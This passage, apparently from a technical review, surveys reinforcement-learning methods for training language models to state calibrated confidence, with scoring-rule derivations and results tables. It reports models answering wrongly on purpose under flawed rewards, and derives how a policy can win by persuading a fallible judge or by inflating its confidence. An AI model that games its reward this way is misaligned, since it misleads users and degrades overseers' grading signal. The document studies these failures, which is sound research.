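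| Brier-log hybrid | *c* | *c* + ln(1 − *c*) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.67 |

The scoring rule and the balance between the two terms both matter. In the fourth row, doubling the weight on calibration makes sabotage the better choice whenever *p* is below one half.

### From overconfident to underconfident

Rewards that all favour honest confidence can still penalise overstatement and understatement differently. Suppose *p* is 0.7. Under correctness minus squared error, stating either 0.9 or 0.5 lowers expected reward by 0.04. Under the hybrid, stating 0.9 lowers it by about 0.13 and stating 0.5 by about 0.05. A policy that cannot estimate *p* exactly will lose less under the hybrid by understating its confidence than by overstating it.

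Tan and colleagues arrange their rewards in this order, from the overconfident end to the underconfident end:

1. correctness only;
2. a family called Overconfidence-*k*, where a larger *k* is closer to correctness only;
3. correctness minus squared error;
4. a family called Underconfidence-*k*, where a larger *k* is closer to the hybrid;
5. the Brier-log hybrid.

The order depends on the function *h*, whose size sets how heavily the reward punishes errors at each level of confidence. For squared error, *h* is constant. For the hybrid, *h* is −1/(1 − *c*), which grows in size as confidence approaches 1, so the reward punishes overstating confidence more than understating it by the same amount. In the Overconfidence-*k* family, *h* is largest in size near zero confidence, so the reward punishes understating more. Correctness only punishes neither error, but it sits at the overconfident end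 because the Overconfidence-*k* formulas approach it as *k* grows.

In theory, every reward on the list except the correctness-only one has the same single best policy, which is to state confidence honestly. The order of the list matters when training stops short of that policy, and the models that Tan and colleagues trained mostly fell in the predicted order. A developer more worried about confident errors than about needless doubt would choose a reward from the hybrid's end of the list.

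### The link to abstention

Kalai and colleagues approach the problem through abstention instead of stated confidence. Their rule gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer, and the question itself states the penalty. Answering then earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, as in the net score that Anthropic reported for AA-Omniscience. Thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 mean penalties of 3 and 9. Giving 1 for a right answer, *t* for abstaining and 0 for an error creates the same incentives.

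Kalai and colleagues tested the rule on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Although the instructions stated the penalty, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

As a training reward, the rule teaches a policy only whether its chance of being right is above or below *t*. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first put a random *t* in each training prompt, but the policy barely adjusted to it. They then had the policy state a confidence *c* and applied the rule afterwards, counting the answer if *c* was at least *t* and treating it as an abstention otherwise. Averaging the result over all possible thresholds gives a reward for the stated confidence.

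Tan and colleagues write this average in a general form. Let *u*(*t*) be the weight on threshold *t*. Thresholds above *c* count as abstentions and earn nothing, so only those up to *c* contribute:

*R*(*c*) = ∫₀ᶜ *u*(*t*) d*t*

*W*(*c*) = −∫₀ᶜ *u*(*t*) *t*/(1 − *t*) d*t*.

If *u*(*t*) = 2(1 − *t*), the first integral is 2*c* − *c*², or 1 − (1 − *c*)², and the second is −*c*². These are the two halves of the reward that Damani and colleagues use. If every threshold has equal weight, the integrals are *c* and *c* + ln(1 − *c*), which give the hybrid reward. The hybrid penalises overconfidence more heavily because the penalty for an error grows quickly with the threshold, reaching 99 points at *t* = 0.99.

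Wu and colleagues avoid such large penalties by rescaling the rule before averaging it. At every threshold *t*, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2*t* − 1. Averaging these rewards across thresholds with equal weight gives exactly correctness minus squared error.

Conversely, Tan and colleagues prove that every reward meeting their weak conditions is a weighted average of abstention rules, plus one constant for right answers and a second, no larger than the first, for wrong answers. Choosing a formula therefore means deciding how much weight to give users who need 60% confidence before they act, compared with users who need 95%.

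### When the judge can be wrong

So far, the reward has depended on whether the answer is actually right, but the proof by Damani and colleagues works for any signal that is either 1 or 0, including a judge's verdict. What follows is derived from their proof, not from an experiment.

Suppose the judge accepts right answers at a rate *s* and wrong ones at a rate *f*, its false-positive rate. The derivation assumes that the judge's errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, so *s* and *f* are the same for every question and every style of answer. The chance that the judge accepts the policy's answer is then

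*a* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

If the reward is the verdict minus the squared difference between the stated confidence and the verdict, the expected reward is *a*² − (*c* − *a*)². This is the earlier formula with *a* in place of *p*, so a stated confidence of *a* maximizes the expected reward.

If a policy is right 40% of the time and a judge accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, the policy does best by stating a confidence of 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 54%. If the judge instead accepts 90% of the wrong answers too, the best stated confidence rises to 90%, although the policy is still right only 40% of the time.

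With the first judge, the formula squeezes all confidences into the range from 30% to 90%, so the distortion depends on the question. A policy with a 10% chance of being right scores best by stating 36%, and one with a 95% chance scores best by stating 87%. The policy is therefore overconfident when its chance of being right is below 75% and underconfident when it is above. Answers that are more likely to be right still get higher confidence, so AUROC need not suffer even though the numbers are wrong. The second judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so its verdicts carry no information about correctness. The best policy states 90% for everything and gains nothing from being right.

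The same error affects abstention rules. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, a policy should decline any question on which it is less than 50% likely to be right. At *p* = 0.4, the first judge would accept 54% of the policy's answers, so answering has a positive expected reward even though the true expected score is −0.2. The problem can arise even where an answer key exists, if a language model decides whether the answer matches it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* warns that such graders, used in four of its ten benchmarks, may accept wrong guesses. Tan and colleagues also list grading errors as a possible source of bias in the confidence a policy learns.

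Real judges are unlikely to satisfy the assumption about their errors, since some wrong answers are more persuasive than others. Suppose the policy's most truthful answer has a 54% chance of acceptance, but the policy can also write a polished, always wrong answer that the judge accepts 80% of the time. The truthful answer earns at most 0.54², or about 0.29, while the polished one earns 0.64 if the policy states 80% confidence. The formula still meets the best-effort condition, but it now rewards effort to win the judge's acceptance. Acceptance rates can also change while a policy learns. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, people accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained.

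The derivation also holds only if the stated confidence does not affect the verdict. Leng and colleagues found that reward models scored the same answer higher when it came with high confidence. Suppose a judge's acceptance rate for an answer rises steadily from 40% at zero confidence to 60% at full confidence. The expected reward is then 2*c*(0.4 + 0.2*c*) − *c*², or 0.8*c* − 0.6*c*², which peaks at a confidence of about 67%. At that confidence, the judge accepts the answer only about 53% of the time, so the policy overstates even its chance of acceptance. Removing the confidence before the judge reads the answer prevents this.

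Switching to another proper score does not help with the judge's other errors, because every proper score is best when the stated confidence equals the chance of the outcome that the reward records, which here is acceptance by the judge. The score therefore rewards the policy for predicting the judge's verdict rather than whether the answer is correct. Someone who knew the rates *s* and *f* could recover *p* from *a*, but estimating those rates requires labels from a source other than the judge.

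## Experiments with known correct answers

When the reward comes from an answer key, the policy cannot learn a judge's mistakes. These experiments therefore show roughly the best result that training on a judge's verdicts could achieve.

### Questions with missing evidence

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with about seven billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from the HotpotQA dataset, which normally require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. These included both relevant paragraphs for a third of the questions, one for another third, and neither for the rest, so the model often had to guess. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the reference answer.

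The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence from 0 to 1. The reward was correctness minus the squared error of its confidence. For comparison, Damani and colleagues trained the same model on correctness alone and asked for its confidence afterwards. They also estimated confidence in that model's answers using a classifier (a second 7B model trained to predict whether an answer was right), a linear probe that made the same prediction from the first model's hidden states, and the average probability of the answer's tokens.

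The table shows results on HotpotQA questions with both relevant paragraphs present, and average results across six unfamiliar datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier | Unfamiliar: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
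| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Same, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Same, with linear probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 53.9% | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Same, with token probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

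After correctness-only training, almost all of the model's stated confidences on HotpotQA were above 0.9, and its accuracy and ECE added up to 1, as they would if every answer had a stated confidence of 1. The calibration reward cut ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Most of the gain came from lowering average confidence to match accuracy. A model with 62.1% accuracy that gave every answer a confidence of 62.1% would have a Brier score of about 0.24, close to the trained model's 0.21.

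On unfamiliar tasks, ECE was 0.21 instead of 0.46, which is a large improvement but still a large error. The classifier came close, at 0.24, but it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones and required running a second model. Averages can also make a model look better calibrated than it is. On CommonsenseQA, the correctness-only model looked well calibrated because it always stated 85% to 100% confidence and happened to be right about 90% of the time.

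The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. When Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. When they asked the correctness-only model to write an analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Training correctness and confidence together also seems to help. In another variant, Damani and colleagues first trained for correctness, then applied the squared-error reward only to the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy held at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53.

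The method also worked on two other models, though less well on the newer Qwen3-8B than on OLMo-2-7B, an open model from another family. With OLMo-2-7B, ECE on HotpotQA was 0.38 after correctness-only training and 0.09 with the calibration reward. With Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.36 and 0.23.

### Mathematics and the supervised warm-up

Damani and colleagues repeated the comparison with 15,000 mathematics problems from Big-Math. On mathematics, the calibration reward gave an ECE of 0.10, against 0.26 for correctness only, with almost the same accuracy (about 73%). The classifier also had an ECE of 0.10, with a higher AUROC than the calibration reward (0.78 against 0.67). On unfamiliar tasks, the calibration reward gave an ECE of 0.25, against 0.49 for correctness only, but its accuracy was lower, at 50.9% against 52.5%.

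The model's analyses of its math solutions were generic and seldom referred to particular steps. To improve them, Damani and colleagues added a supervised warm-up before reinforcement learning. They took the base model's solutions to 500 problems, had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 write an analysis of each, and trained the base model on the results. ECE then fell to 0.08 on mathematics and 0.18 on unfamiliar tasks, but accuracy on those tasks dropped to 43.8%.

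The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to put arbitrary numbers there raised accuracy to 49.8%, but also raised ECE to 0.21. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from a formatting habit the model had picked up from mathematics.

### Wrong answers given on purpose

Tan and colleagues identified flaws in some reward formulas theoretically, then tested whether models exploit them. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on four datasets: BigMath, the harder DeepMath-103K, HotpotQA, and a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random. They also trained Qwen3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, on some of these datasets. The table gives Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy on selected groups of questions.

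| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| Correctness minus log loss | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| Correctness minus 0.19 × log loss | 31.4% | 53.3% | 62.7% | 20.9% | 65.4% |
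| Correctness minus squared error | 31.2% | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 65.0% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 31.7% | 33.1% | 61.1% | 19.2% | 64.4% |

The two flawed formulas, in the second and third rows, both reduced accuracy to zero on DeepMath. On the modified HotpotQA, the models gave up on only some questions. Log loss cut accuracy by about two thirds on easy questions and by nine tenths on hard ones. Doubling the squared error reduced accuracy less, as the theory predicts. When Tan and colleagues rewarded models only for calibration, accuracy was close to zero on all four datasets.

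A flaw in the formula did not always lead models to answer wrongly on purpose. On hard BigMath problems, where the model was right only about a third of the time, doubling the squared-error penalty should have encouraged deliberate errors, but accuracy barely changed. Damani and colleagues also got mixed results with log loss. They built a toy task in which a model sees up to five random draws from five options and predicts the next one. The model trained with log loss always gave an invalid answer at zero confidence, while the one trained with squared error was right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, the log-loss model still got 59.5% right and showed no sign of deliberate errors.

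Some of this behavior is closer to abstention than to deception. Tan and colleagues found responses such as "Unknown" with zero confidence, which they score as wrong. When the paragraph containing the answer is missing, many users would prefer such a response to a guess. Tan and colleagues leave open which response a developer should encourage.

The Brier-log hybrid also lost much of its accuracy on DeepMath, although it passes their strictest test. It gives very little reward for an honest answer that is unlikely to be right, which may have given the model too little incentive to keep trying on hard problems.

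The predicted biases mostly appeared. Correctness-only training left models the most overconfident, and overconfidence tended to be lower for rewards closer to the hybrid in the list. On BigMath, both correctness minus squared error and the hybrid produced well-calibrated models. The one exception was Qwen3 4B on DeepMath, where many responses had an invalid format, which lowered measured accuracy and distorted the comparison with confidence.

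### Later rewards: accuracy and transfer

Wu and colleagues trained a 4B Qwen3 model on competition mathematics with their threshold-averaged version of correctness minus squared error, a method they call behaviorally calibrated reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the model had a smoothed ECE of 0.03 and an accuracy of 75.5%, compared with 0.22 and 70.5% after correctness-only training. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 harder problems, smoothed ECE was 0.18 instead of 0.56, again with no loss of accuracy.

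They then tested the model on SimpleQA's factual questions. Training lowered its smoothed ECE from 0.82 to 0.46 and raised its AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70. Wu and colleagues call the calibration error comparable to that of much larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 0.45, but both models were badly calibrated. Their model answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, so an error of 0.46 means that it still greatly overstated its chances of being right.

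In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) had the model state its confidence in its reasoning, *r*, as well as in its answer, *a*. The reward is correctness minus squared error, minus a multiple of (*a* − *r*)² if the answer is right or of *r*² if it is wrong. They aimed to lower the model's confidence in its answer when its confidence in its reasoning is low.

This reward is no longer a proper score for the answer's confidence. If both multiples are 1 and an answer has a 50% chance of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model states 40% confidence in the answer and 20% in the reasoning. The formula therefore rewards understated confidence, which can improve ECE when a model would otherwise be overconfident.

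Lee and Lee trained several models on Big-Math with their own reward and earlier ones, so the rewards can be compared directly. They then tested the models on six unfamiliar sets of factual and reasoning questions.

| Model and reward | Mathematics: accuracy | ECE | Unfamiliar: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | | | | |
| Correctness only | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
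| Behavioral calibration | 54.8% | 0.23 | 47.0% | 0.22 |
| RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| **Qwen3-8B** | | | | |
| Correctness only | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.48 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 |
| Behavioral calibration | 66.0% | 0.17 | 51.4% | 0.31 |
| RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 |
| **Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1** | | | | |
| Correctness only | 59.5% | 0.35 | 40.5% | 0.53 |
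| Correctness minus squared error | 52.1% | 0.29 | 42.1% | 0.28 |
| RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.25 | 43.3% | 0.19 |

Rewarding correctness minus squared error lowered accuracy on mathematics by less than one point for Qwen3-8B but by more than seven for the Llama model. RL-ARC reduced these losses and had the lowest ECE throughout.

For Qwen2.5-7B, however, AUROC on unfamiliar tasks was 0.54 with either RL-ARC or correctness minus squared error. RL-ARC made that model less overconfident without making it better at recognizing its mistakes. Separate tests of the two added terms are consistent with this. ECE on unfamiliar tasks was 0.15 with only the penalty on wrong answers and 0.21 with only the term for right answers, which was about the same as with neither term. On Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC did improve AUROC, from 0.66 to 0.69 on unfamiliar tasks and from 0.76 to 0.83 on mathematics.

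### Confidence values that training never samples

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen outputs that the policy produces. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies this to stated confidence: if a policy never writes "40%" during training, no reward can teach it when 40% would be right.

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions and on deciding whether a prompt was safe. It measured confidence as the probability of the token that gives the final decision, such as "Safe". Before training, that probability was above 0.99 in at least 94% of sampled responses, so there were almost no cautious responses to reward.

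To find out why, they replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another example that led to a different decision. The model switched to the new decision at least 92% of the time, still with a probability close to 1. The final token therefore reflects the reasoning's conclusion, and its probability is little indication of whether that conclusion is right.

Yaldiz and colleagues' remedy is to train that token directly. The target is a probability of 1 if the decision is right, and an even spread over all the options if it is wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the rest of the response. On CommonsenseQA, this reduced the 8B model's ECE from 0.15 to 0.11, while accuracy fell from 83.8% to 82.4%. The largest loss of accuracy in any of their comparisons was 2.7 points, for the 4B model on the same dataset. On OpenBookQA, a similar dataset they did not train on, the 8B model's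 ECE fell from 0.05 to 0.02 and accuracy rose slightly. Their transfer tests are easier than those of Damani and colleagues because the new tasks closely resemble the training tasks.

The even spread leaves some overconfidence. If a model chooses between two options and is right 88% of the time, the average target for its chosen option is 0.88 + 0.12/2, or 0.94, which is 0.06 above its accuracy. Yaldiz and colleagues measured a similar ECE, 0.07, for the 8B model on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where it was right 88% of the time. Supervised training on the decision alone gave a lower ECE there, 0.04, with similar accuracy, but averaged over all their tests it was about three points less accurate than correctness-only reinforcement learning.

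Written confidence has a milder form of the same problem. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, found that even after calibration training, stated confidences clustered on a few values, equivalent to fewer than ten used equally often. Right and wrong answers often received the same confidence, which lowers AUROC. Their method instead reserves two special tokens and calculates confidence from the tokens' relative probability. Training can then adjust the confidence directly, without relying on the model to sample a better number. In their tests on mathematics and code, this method had the best accuracy and calibration.

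A model's habits can also survive training even when it could output other numbers. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers to each question, with a confidence for each. The three confidences tended to add up to 1, even on hard HotpotQA questions where all three answers were usually wrong. ECE for the first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a model that gave a single answer.

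Their single-answer results varied widely by task. On medical diagnosis, the calibration reward cut ECE from 0.34 to 0.02. A reliable answer key was not enough for good calibration on short programming problems, where tests could check every program but ECE was still 0.53 with the calibration reward, compared with 0.56 with correctness-only training.

### Where the answer key runs out

None of these experiments trained a model larger than about eight billion parameters, and Yaldiz and colleagues found no consistent effect of size on calibration between 1.7 and 8 billion. The results therefore give little basis for predicting how the same training would affect a frontier model.

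The training questions were also unusually easy to grade. Damani and colleagues kept only Big-Math problems with numerical answers, because grading errors could make training unstable.

Training on questions with an answer key might also improve calibration on questions without one, but these studies did not test this, because their unfamiliar tasks all had reference answers. Even on those tasks, the results varied. After training with calibration rewards, Qwen2.5-7B's ECE on unfamiliar tasks was well above its level on the training tasks in the experiments by Damani and colleagues, but slightly below it when Lee and Lee trained the model on mathematics. Testing whether a model trained on trivia or mathematics expresses the right amount of doubt about a legal argument would require people or a judge to decide which arguments were sound.

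The experiments also cannot show how much a policy would learn to persuade a judge, or how that would affect its confidence, because grading against an answer key does not reward wrong answers for being persuasive.

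## Experiments that train confidence on a judge's verdicts

A paragraph about a disease or a court case has no single reference answer, and some of its sentences can be true while others are false. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to state their confidence in such text, basing the reward on a judge's rating of each sentence. Other researchers had the judge estimate how a reader would respond to an answer, or had the model judge itself.

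### The judge as fact-checker

In LoVeC, the model writes a paragraph about a topic and gives a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. When asked about stiff person syndrome, a trained model gave a 4 to its false claim that a lack of dopamine causes the condition and a 2 to its false claim that antibiotics treat it. It did less well on *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a US Supreme Court case about expert testimony. It gave an 8 to its false claim that the ruling made a panel of advisers responsible for screening scientific evidence, then correctly assigned that role to the trial judge a few sentences later.

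The judge in the reinforcement learning runs was a frozen copy of the model being trained. That model wrote from memory, but the judge had the advantage of access to the top ten Google results for each topic. The topics came from WildHallu, a dataset of topics from people's conversations with chatbots. The judge rated each sentence from 0 (completely incorrect) to 10 (completely correct).

The reward compares that rating with the stated confidence. If *y* is the rating and *c* the confidence, both divided by 10, the log loss is

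*L* = −*y* ln *c* − (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *c*).

The program limits *c* to a range slightly narrower than 0 to 1, converts the loss to 10(1 − *L*/6.9), and raises the absolute value of the result to the power 1.5, keeping the original sign. It then adds up to 1.5 points for a sentence that the judge rates as correct. A sentence with a rating of 0 earns about 17 points at confidence 9 but loses about 32 at confidence 10, which strongly discourages complete certainty.

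This formula still has the flaw that Tan and colleagues identified in log loss. If a sentence is equally likely to be rated 10 or 0, it earns about 28 points on average with confidence 5, while a deliberately false sentence with confidence 0 earns about 32. The models did not exploit this during their single pass through the training data. Llama-3-8B's average factuality score was 0.72 before training and 0.73 after reinforcement learning, and its answers stayed about 130 words long.

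Zhang and colleagues evaluated the trained models using ratings from GPT-4o, which also had evidence to consult. Two people rated 312 of the sentences, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.88 with GPT-4o's. This is good evidence that GPT-4o put the sentences in the right order, but not that its ratings were at the right level. If it rated every sentence one point too high, the correlation would be the same but the calibration figures would be wrong. Zhang and colleagues did not run the same check on the smaller judge that supplied the reward.

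The table shows how well Llama-3-8B assigned confidence scores to the sentences of a fixed text. This version of ECE allows for partly correct sentences, and the last column is the rank correlation between confidence and factuality on WildHallu. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs, without sampling new ones. Here, both outputs in a pair contained the same sentences, but one used GPT-4o's ratings as the confidence scores and the other used different, random numbers.

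| Training | WildHallu: ECE | Brier | Biographies: ECE | Brier | PopQA: ECE | Brier | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.108 | 0.241 | 0.209 | 0.237 | 0.217 | 0.09 |
| Supervised only | 0.152 | 0.091 | 0.258 | 0.166 | 0.259 | 0.180 | 0.51 |
| GRPO, with the frozen copy as judge | 0.025 | 0.057 | 0.042 | 0.085 | 0.062 | 0.113 | 0.57 |
| DPO, with GPT-4o's ratings | 0.050 | 0.060 | 0.073 | 0.090 | 0.017 | 0.096 | 0.60 |

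The untrained model had a low ECE on WildHallu, but its confidence was almost unrelated to which sentences were true. The model learned to rank sentences mostly from supervised training. Reinforcement learning mainly corrected the level of its confidence, and did so on two datasets not used in training. The GRPO model's ECE on WildHallu was higher, at 0.082, when it wrote its own text instead of scoring a fixed text.

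The supervised stage before GRPO used GPT-4o's ratings, so the GRPO result does not come from self-judging alone. Because GPT-4o also graded the tests, some of the improvement could reflect a better match to GPT-4o's standards. To test the value of GPT-4o's ratings in the DPO version, Zhang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B label the training data instead. On WildHallu, ECE rose from 0.050 to 0.098 and the Brier score from 0.060 to 0.072.

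TriviaQA is a set of short trivia questions with an answer key, so results on it do not depend on GPT-4o's ratings of long answers. A baseline that simply asked for a confidence had an ECE of 0.69 and an AUROC of 0.50. The GRPO model, which had trained only on paragraphs, had an ECE of 0.063 and an AUROC of 0.69. The supervised model had a lower ECE, 0.020, but an AUROC of only 0.56. Training on the judge's ratings therefore carried over to a different kind of question, and its advantage over supervised training was better separation of right answers from wrong ones. An earlier method that trained on TriviaQA itself did considerably better than the GRPO model, with an ECE of 0.022 and an AUROC of 0.86.

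The form of the reward also mattered. ECE on WildHallu was 0.087 when squared error replaced log loss, and 0.108 when the absolute difference did. Zhang and colleagues attribute log loss's advantage to its being a proper scoring rule, but squared error is one too. Log loss's steep penalty for confident errors is a more likely explanation.

Another test shows that the model's confidence in each sentence depended partly on the scores it had given earlier sentences. When Zhang and colleagues hid those scores, the rank correlation fell from 0.57 to 0.43 and ECE rose from 0.025 to 0.044.

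### The judge as a simulated reader

Two studies from 2024 used a model to predict what a reader would conclude from an answer. With this method, researchers can train the confidence a policy expresses through tone and detail as well as through numbers.

In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) sampled ten answers to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions from Mistral-7B, an open model. They used an answer key to check whether each answer was right. A second copy of Mistral-7B, acting as the judge, or listener, read each response and gave a probability of accepting it.

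The listener was supposed to react only to how sure the response sounded. Telling it to ignore its own knowledge did not work well, especially when the speaker and listener were the same model, so the researchers also blanked out the answer. The listener could still read the hedges, the explanation and any invented backstory, such as a claim to remember seeing the film in question at the cinema.

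Stengel-Eskin and colleagues counted an answer as accepted if the listener's probability was above 0.66, the median in the training data. They then ranked the combinations:

1. right and accepted, or wrong and rejected (equally good);
2. right but rejected;
3. wrong but accepted.

The speaker was trained with DPO on pairs of answers that differed in this ranking. The ranking places false confidence below needless doubt, but it doesn't measure degrees of confidence. An answer the listener would accept with 70% probability counts the same as one it would accept with 99%.

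Across three models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the AUROC of the listener's acceptance probabilities rose by 0.21 on average and their calibration error fell by 0.08. These tests checked answers against an answer key, but the listener was the same model that had guided the training, so the speakers could have learned what that particular model tends to accept. A test with people makes this less of a concern. On 100 trivia questions, people accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from a trained model, without rejecting right ones significantly more often. The trained models also hedged more when unsure and said "I don't know" more often on questions they were likely to get wrong.

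*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar idea to longer texts. A reader uses the model's text to forecast the answer to a question, and the model is trained to make those forecasts well calibrated. Collecting human forecasts throughout training would have been expensive, so Band and colleagues trained with simulated readers and tested the result on people. The trained model improved the calibration of people's forecasts, which were about as accurate as, or more accurate than, forecasts made using models trained for factual accuracy. The improvement carried over to scientific questions. In a simulated evaluation, the model also made calibrated claims in biographies, which it had not been trained to write.

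How far a simulated reader can replace a person depends on whether it understands hedging words as people do. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* compared model and human ratings of hedged answers written by four commercial models. Crowdworkers rated how confident each of 10,000 answers sounded, from 0 to 100, with five people rating each answer. When GPT-5 rated the answers with a simple prompt, its root-mean-square error was about 14 points relative to the average human rating. With a prompt from earlier research on faithful calibration, the error was about 17 points. A much smaller model trained on human ratings had an error of about 7 points.

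These figures probably make people's readings look more uniform than they are. The researchers kept only ratings within one standard deviation of the average given by their most reliable workers for that level of confidence, which left 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings. Nearly nine in ten of the 1,622 answers in the final test set expressed moderate or low confidence, so it provides little evidence of how people read strong certainty. Even so, an error of 14 points is large enough to matter in training. A policy could learn wording that gives the simulated reader the right impression but still leaves people too sure or too doubtful.

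### The model as its own judge

A model can also act as judge without any outside evidence. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) had a frozen model write ten solutions to each problem, each starting with a different one of its ten most likely first tokens. For each token in the final answer, they measured the gap between the probabilities of the model's two most likely options. They ranked the solutions by their average gap, trained a reward model on the rankings, and used it to train the original model with PPO.

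They measured calibration against answer keys, using the probabilities of the answer tokens rather than a stated confidence. On two sets of school arithmetic problems, the ECE of a 7B Qwen model fell from 0.21 to 0.18 on one and from 0.43 to 0.42 on the other. For Gemma 2 2B, it rose slightly on both, from 0.074 to 0.078 and from 0.122 to 0.125. These changes are small, and Gemma's do not fit the researchers' summary that the method improved calibration on every task. The method still compared well with PPO, which raised ECE for both models on both sets when it used a leading reward model trained on preference data.

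On the harder set, GSM8K, the Qwen model's accuracy rose from 54% to 59%. Accuracy and ECE then added up to about 1, which suggests the model was nearly certain of every answer. The reward encourages this because it favors solutions the model is sure of and contains no information about which ones are right.

Liu and colleagues use self-judgment in a more limited way and compare it with a separate estimate. They aim for faithful calibration, meaning that the confidence the model states for each sentence should match its internal confidence. They estimate internal confidence by sampling other answers to the same question and having a larger model, Qwen3-32B, check whether those answers agree with the sentence. The reward gives a weight of 12 to matching this estimate and a weight of 1 each to correctness and factual calibration, which they judge against reference answers.

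After each answer, the policy reads the question and its own response and predicts, from 0 to 1, how well its stated confidence matches its internal confidence. Call this prediction *F*pred. The actual level, *F*gold, is the share of sentences whose stated confidence is within 0.10 of the estimate. The quality of the self-judgment is

*Z* = 1 − (*F*pred − *F*gold)².

Let *f* be the faithfulness part of an answer's reward and *o* the rest, with *f̄* and *ō* as their averages over all the answers sampled for the question. In ordinary GRPO without rescaling, the answer's advantage is (*o* − *ō*) + (*f* − *f̄*). Liu and colleagues change this only for answers with above-average faithfulness, whose advantage becomes

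(*o* − *ō*) + (*f* − *f̄*)(1 + *Z*).

Suppose three of an answer's four sentences have a well-matched confidence, so *F*gold is 0.75. If the policy predicts 0.95, *Z* is 0.96 and the faithfulness part of the advantage grows by a factor of 1.96. If it predicts 0.25, the factor is still 1.75. An answer with above-average faithfulness therefore gets most of the extra weight however well the policy judged it.

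Liu and colleagues trained the models on 2,000 questions from PopQA, many of them about obscure people and works, and tested them on ten datasets. Their faithfulness score has a maximum of 1, when stated confidence perfectly matches the model's internal confidence, and is 0.5 when the two are unrelated. The Brier score in the table compares internal confidence, not stated confidence, with correctness.

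| Model and training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B** | | | |
| None | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| With self-judgment | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | |
| None | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| With self-judgment | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |

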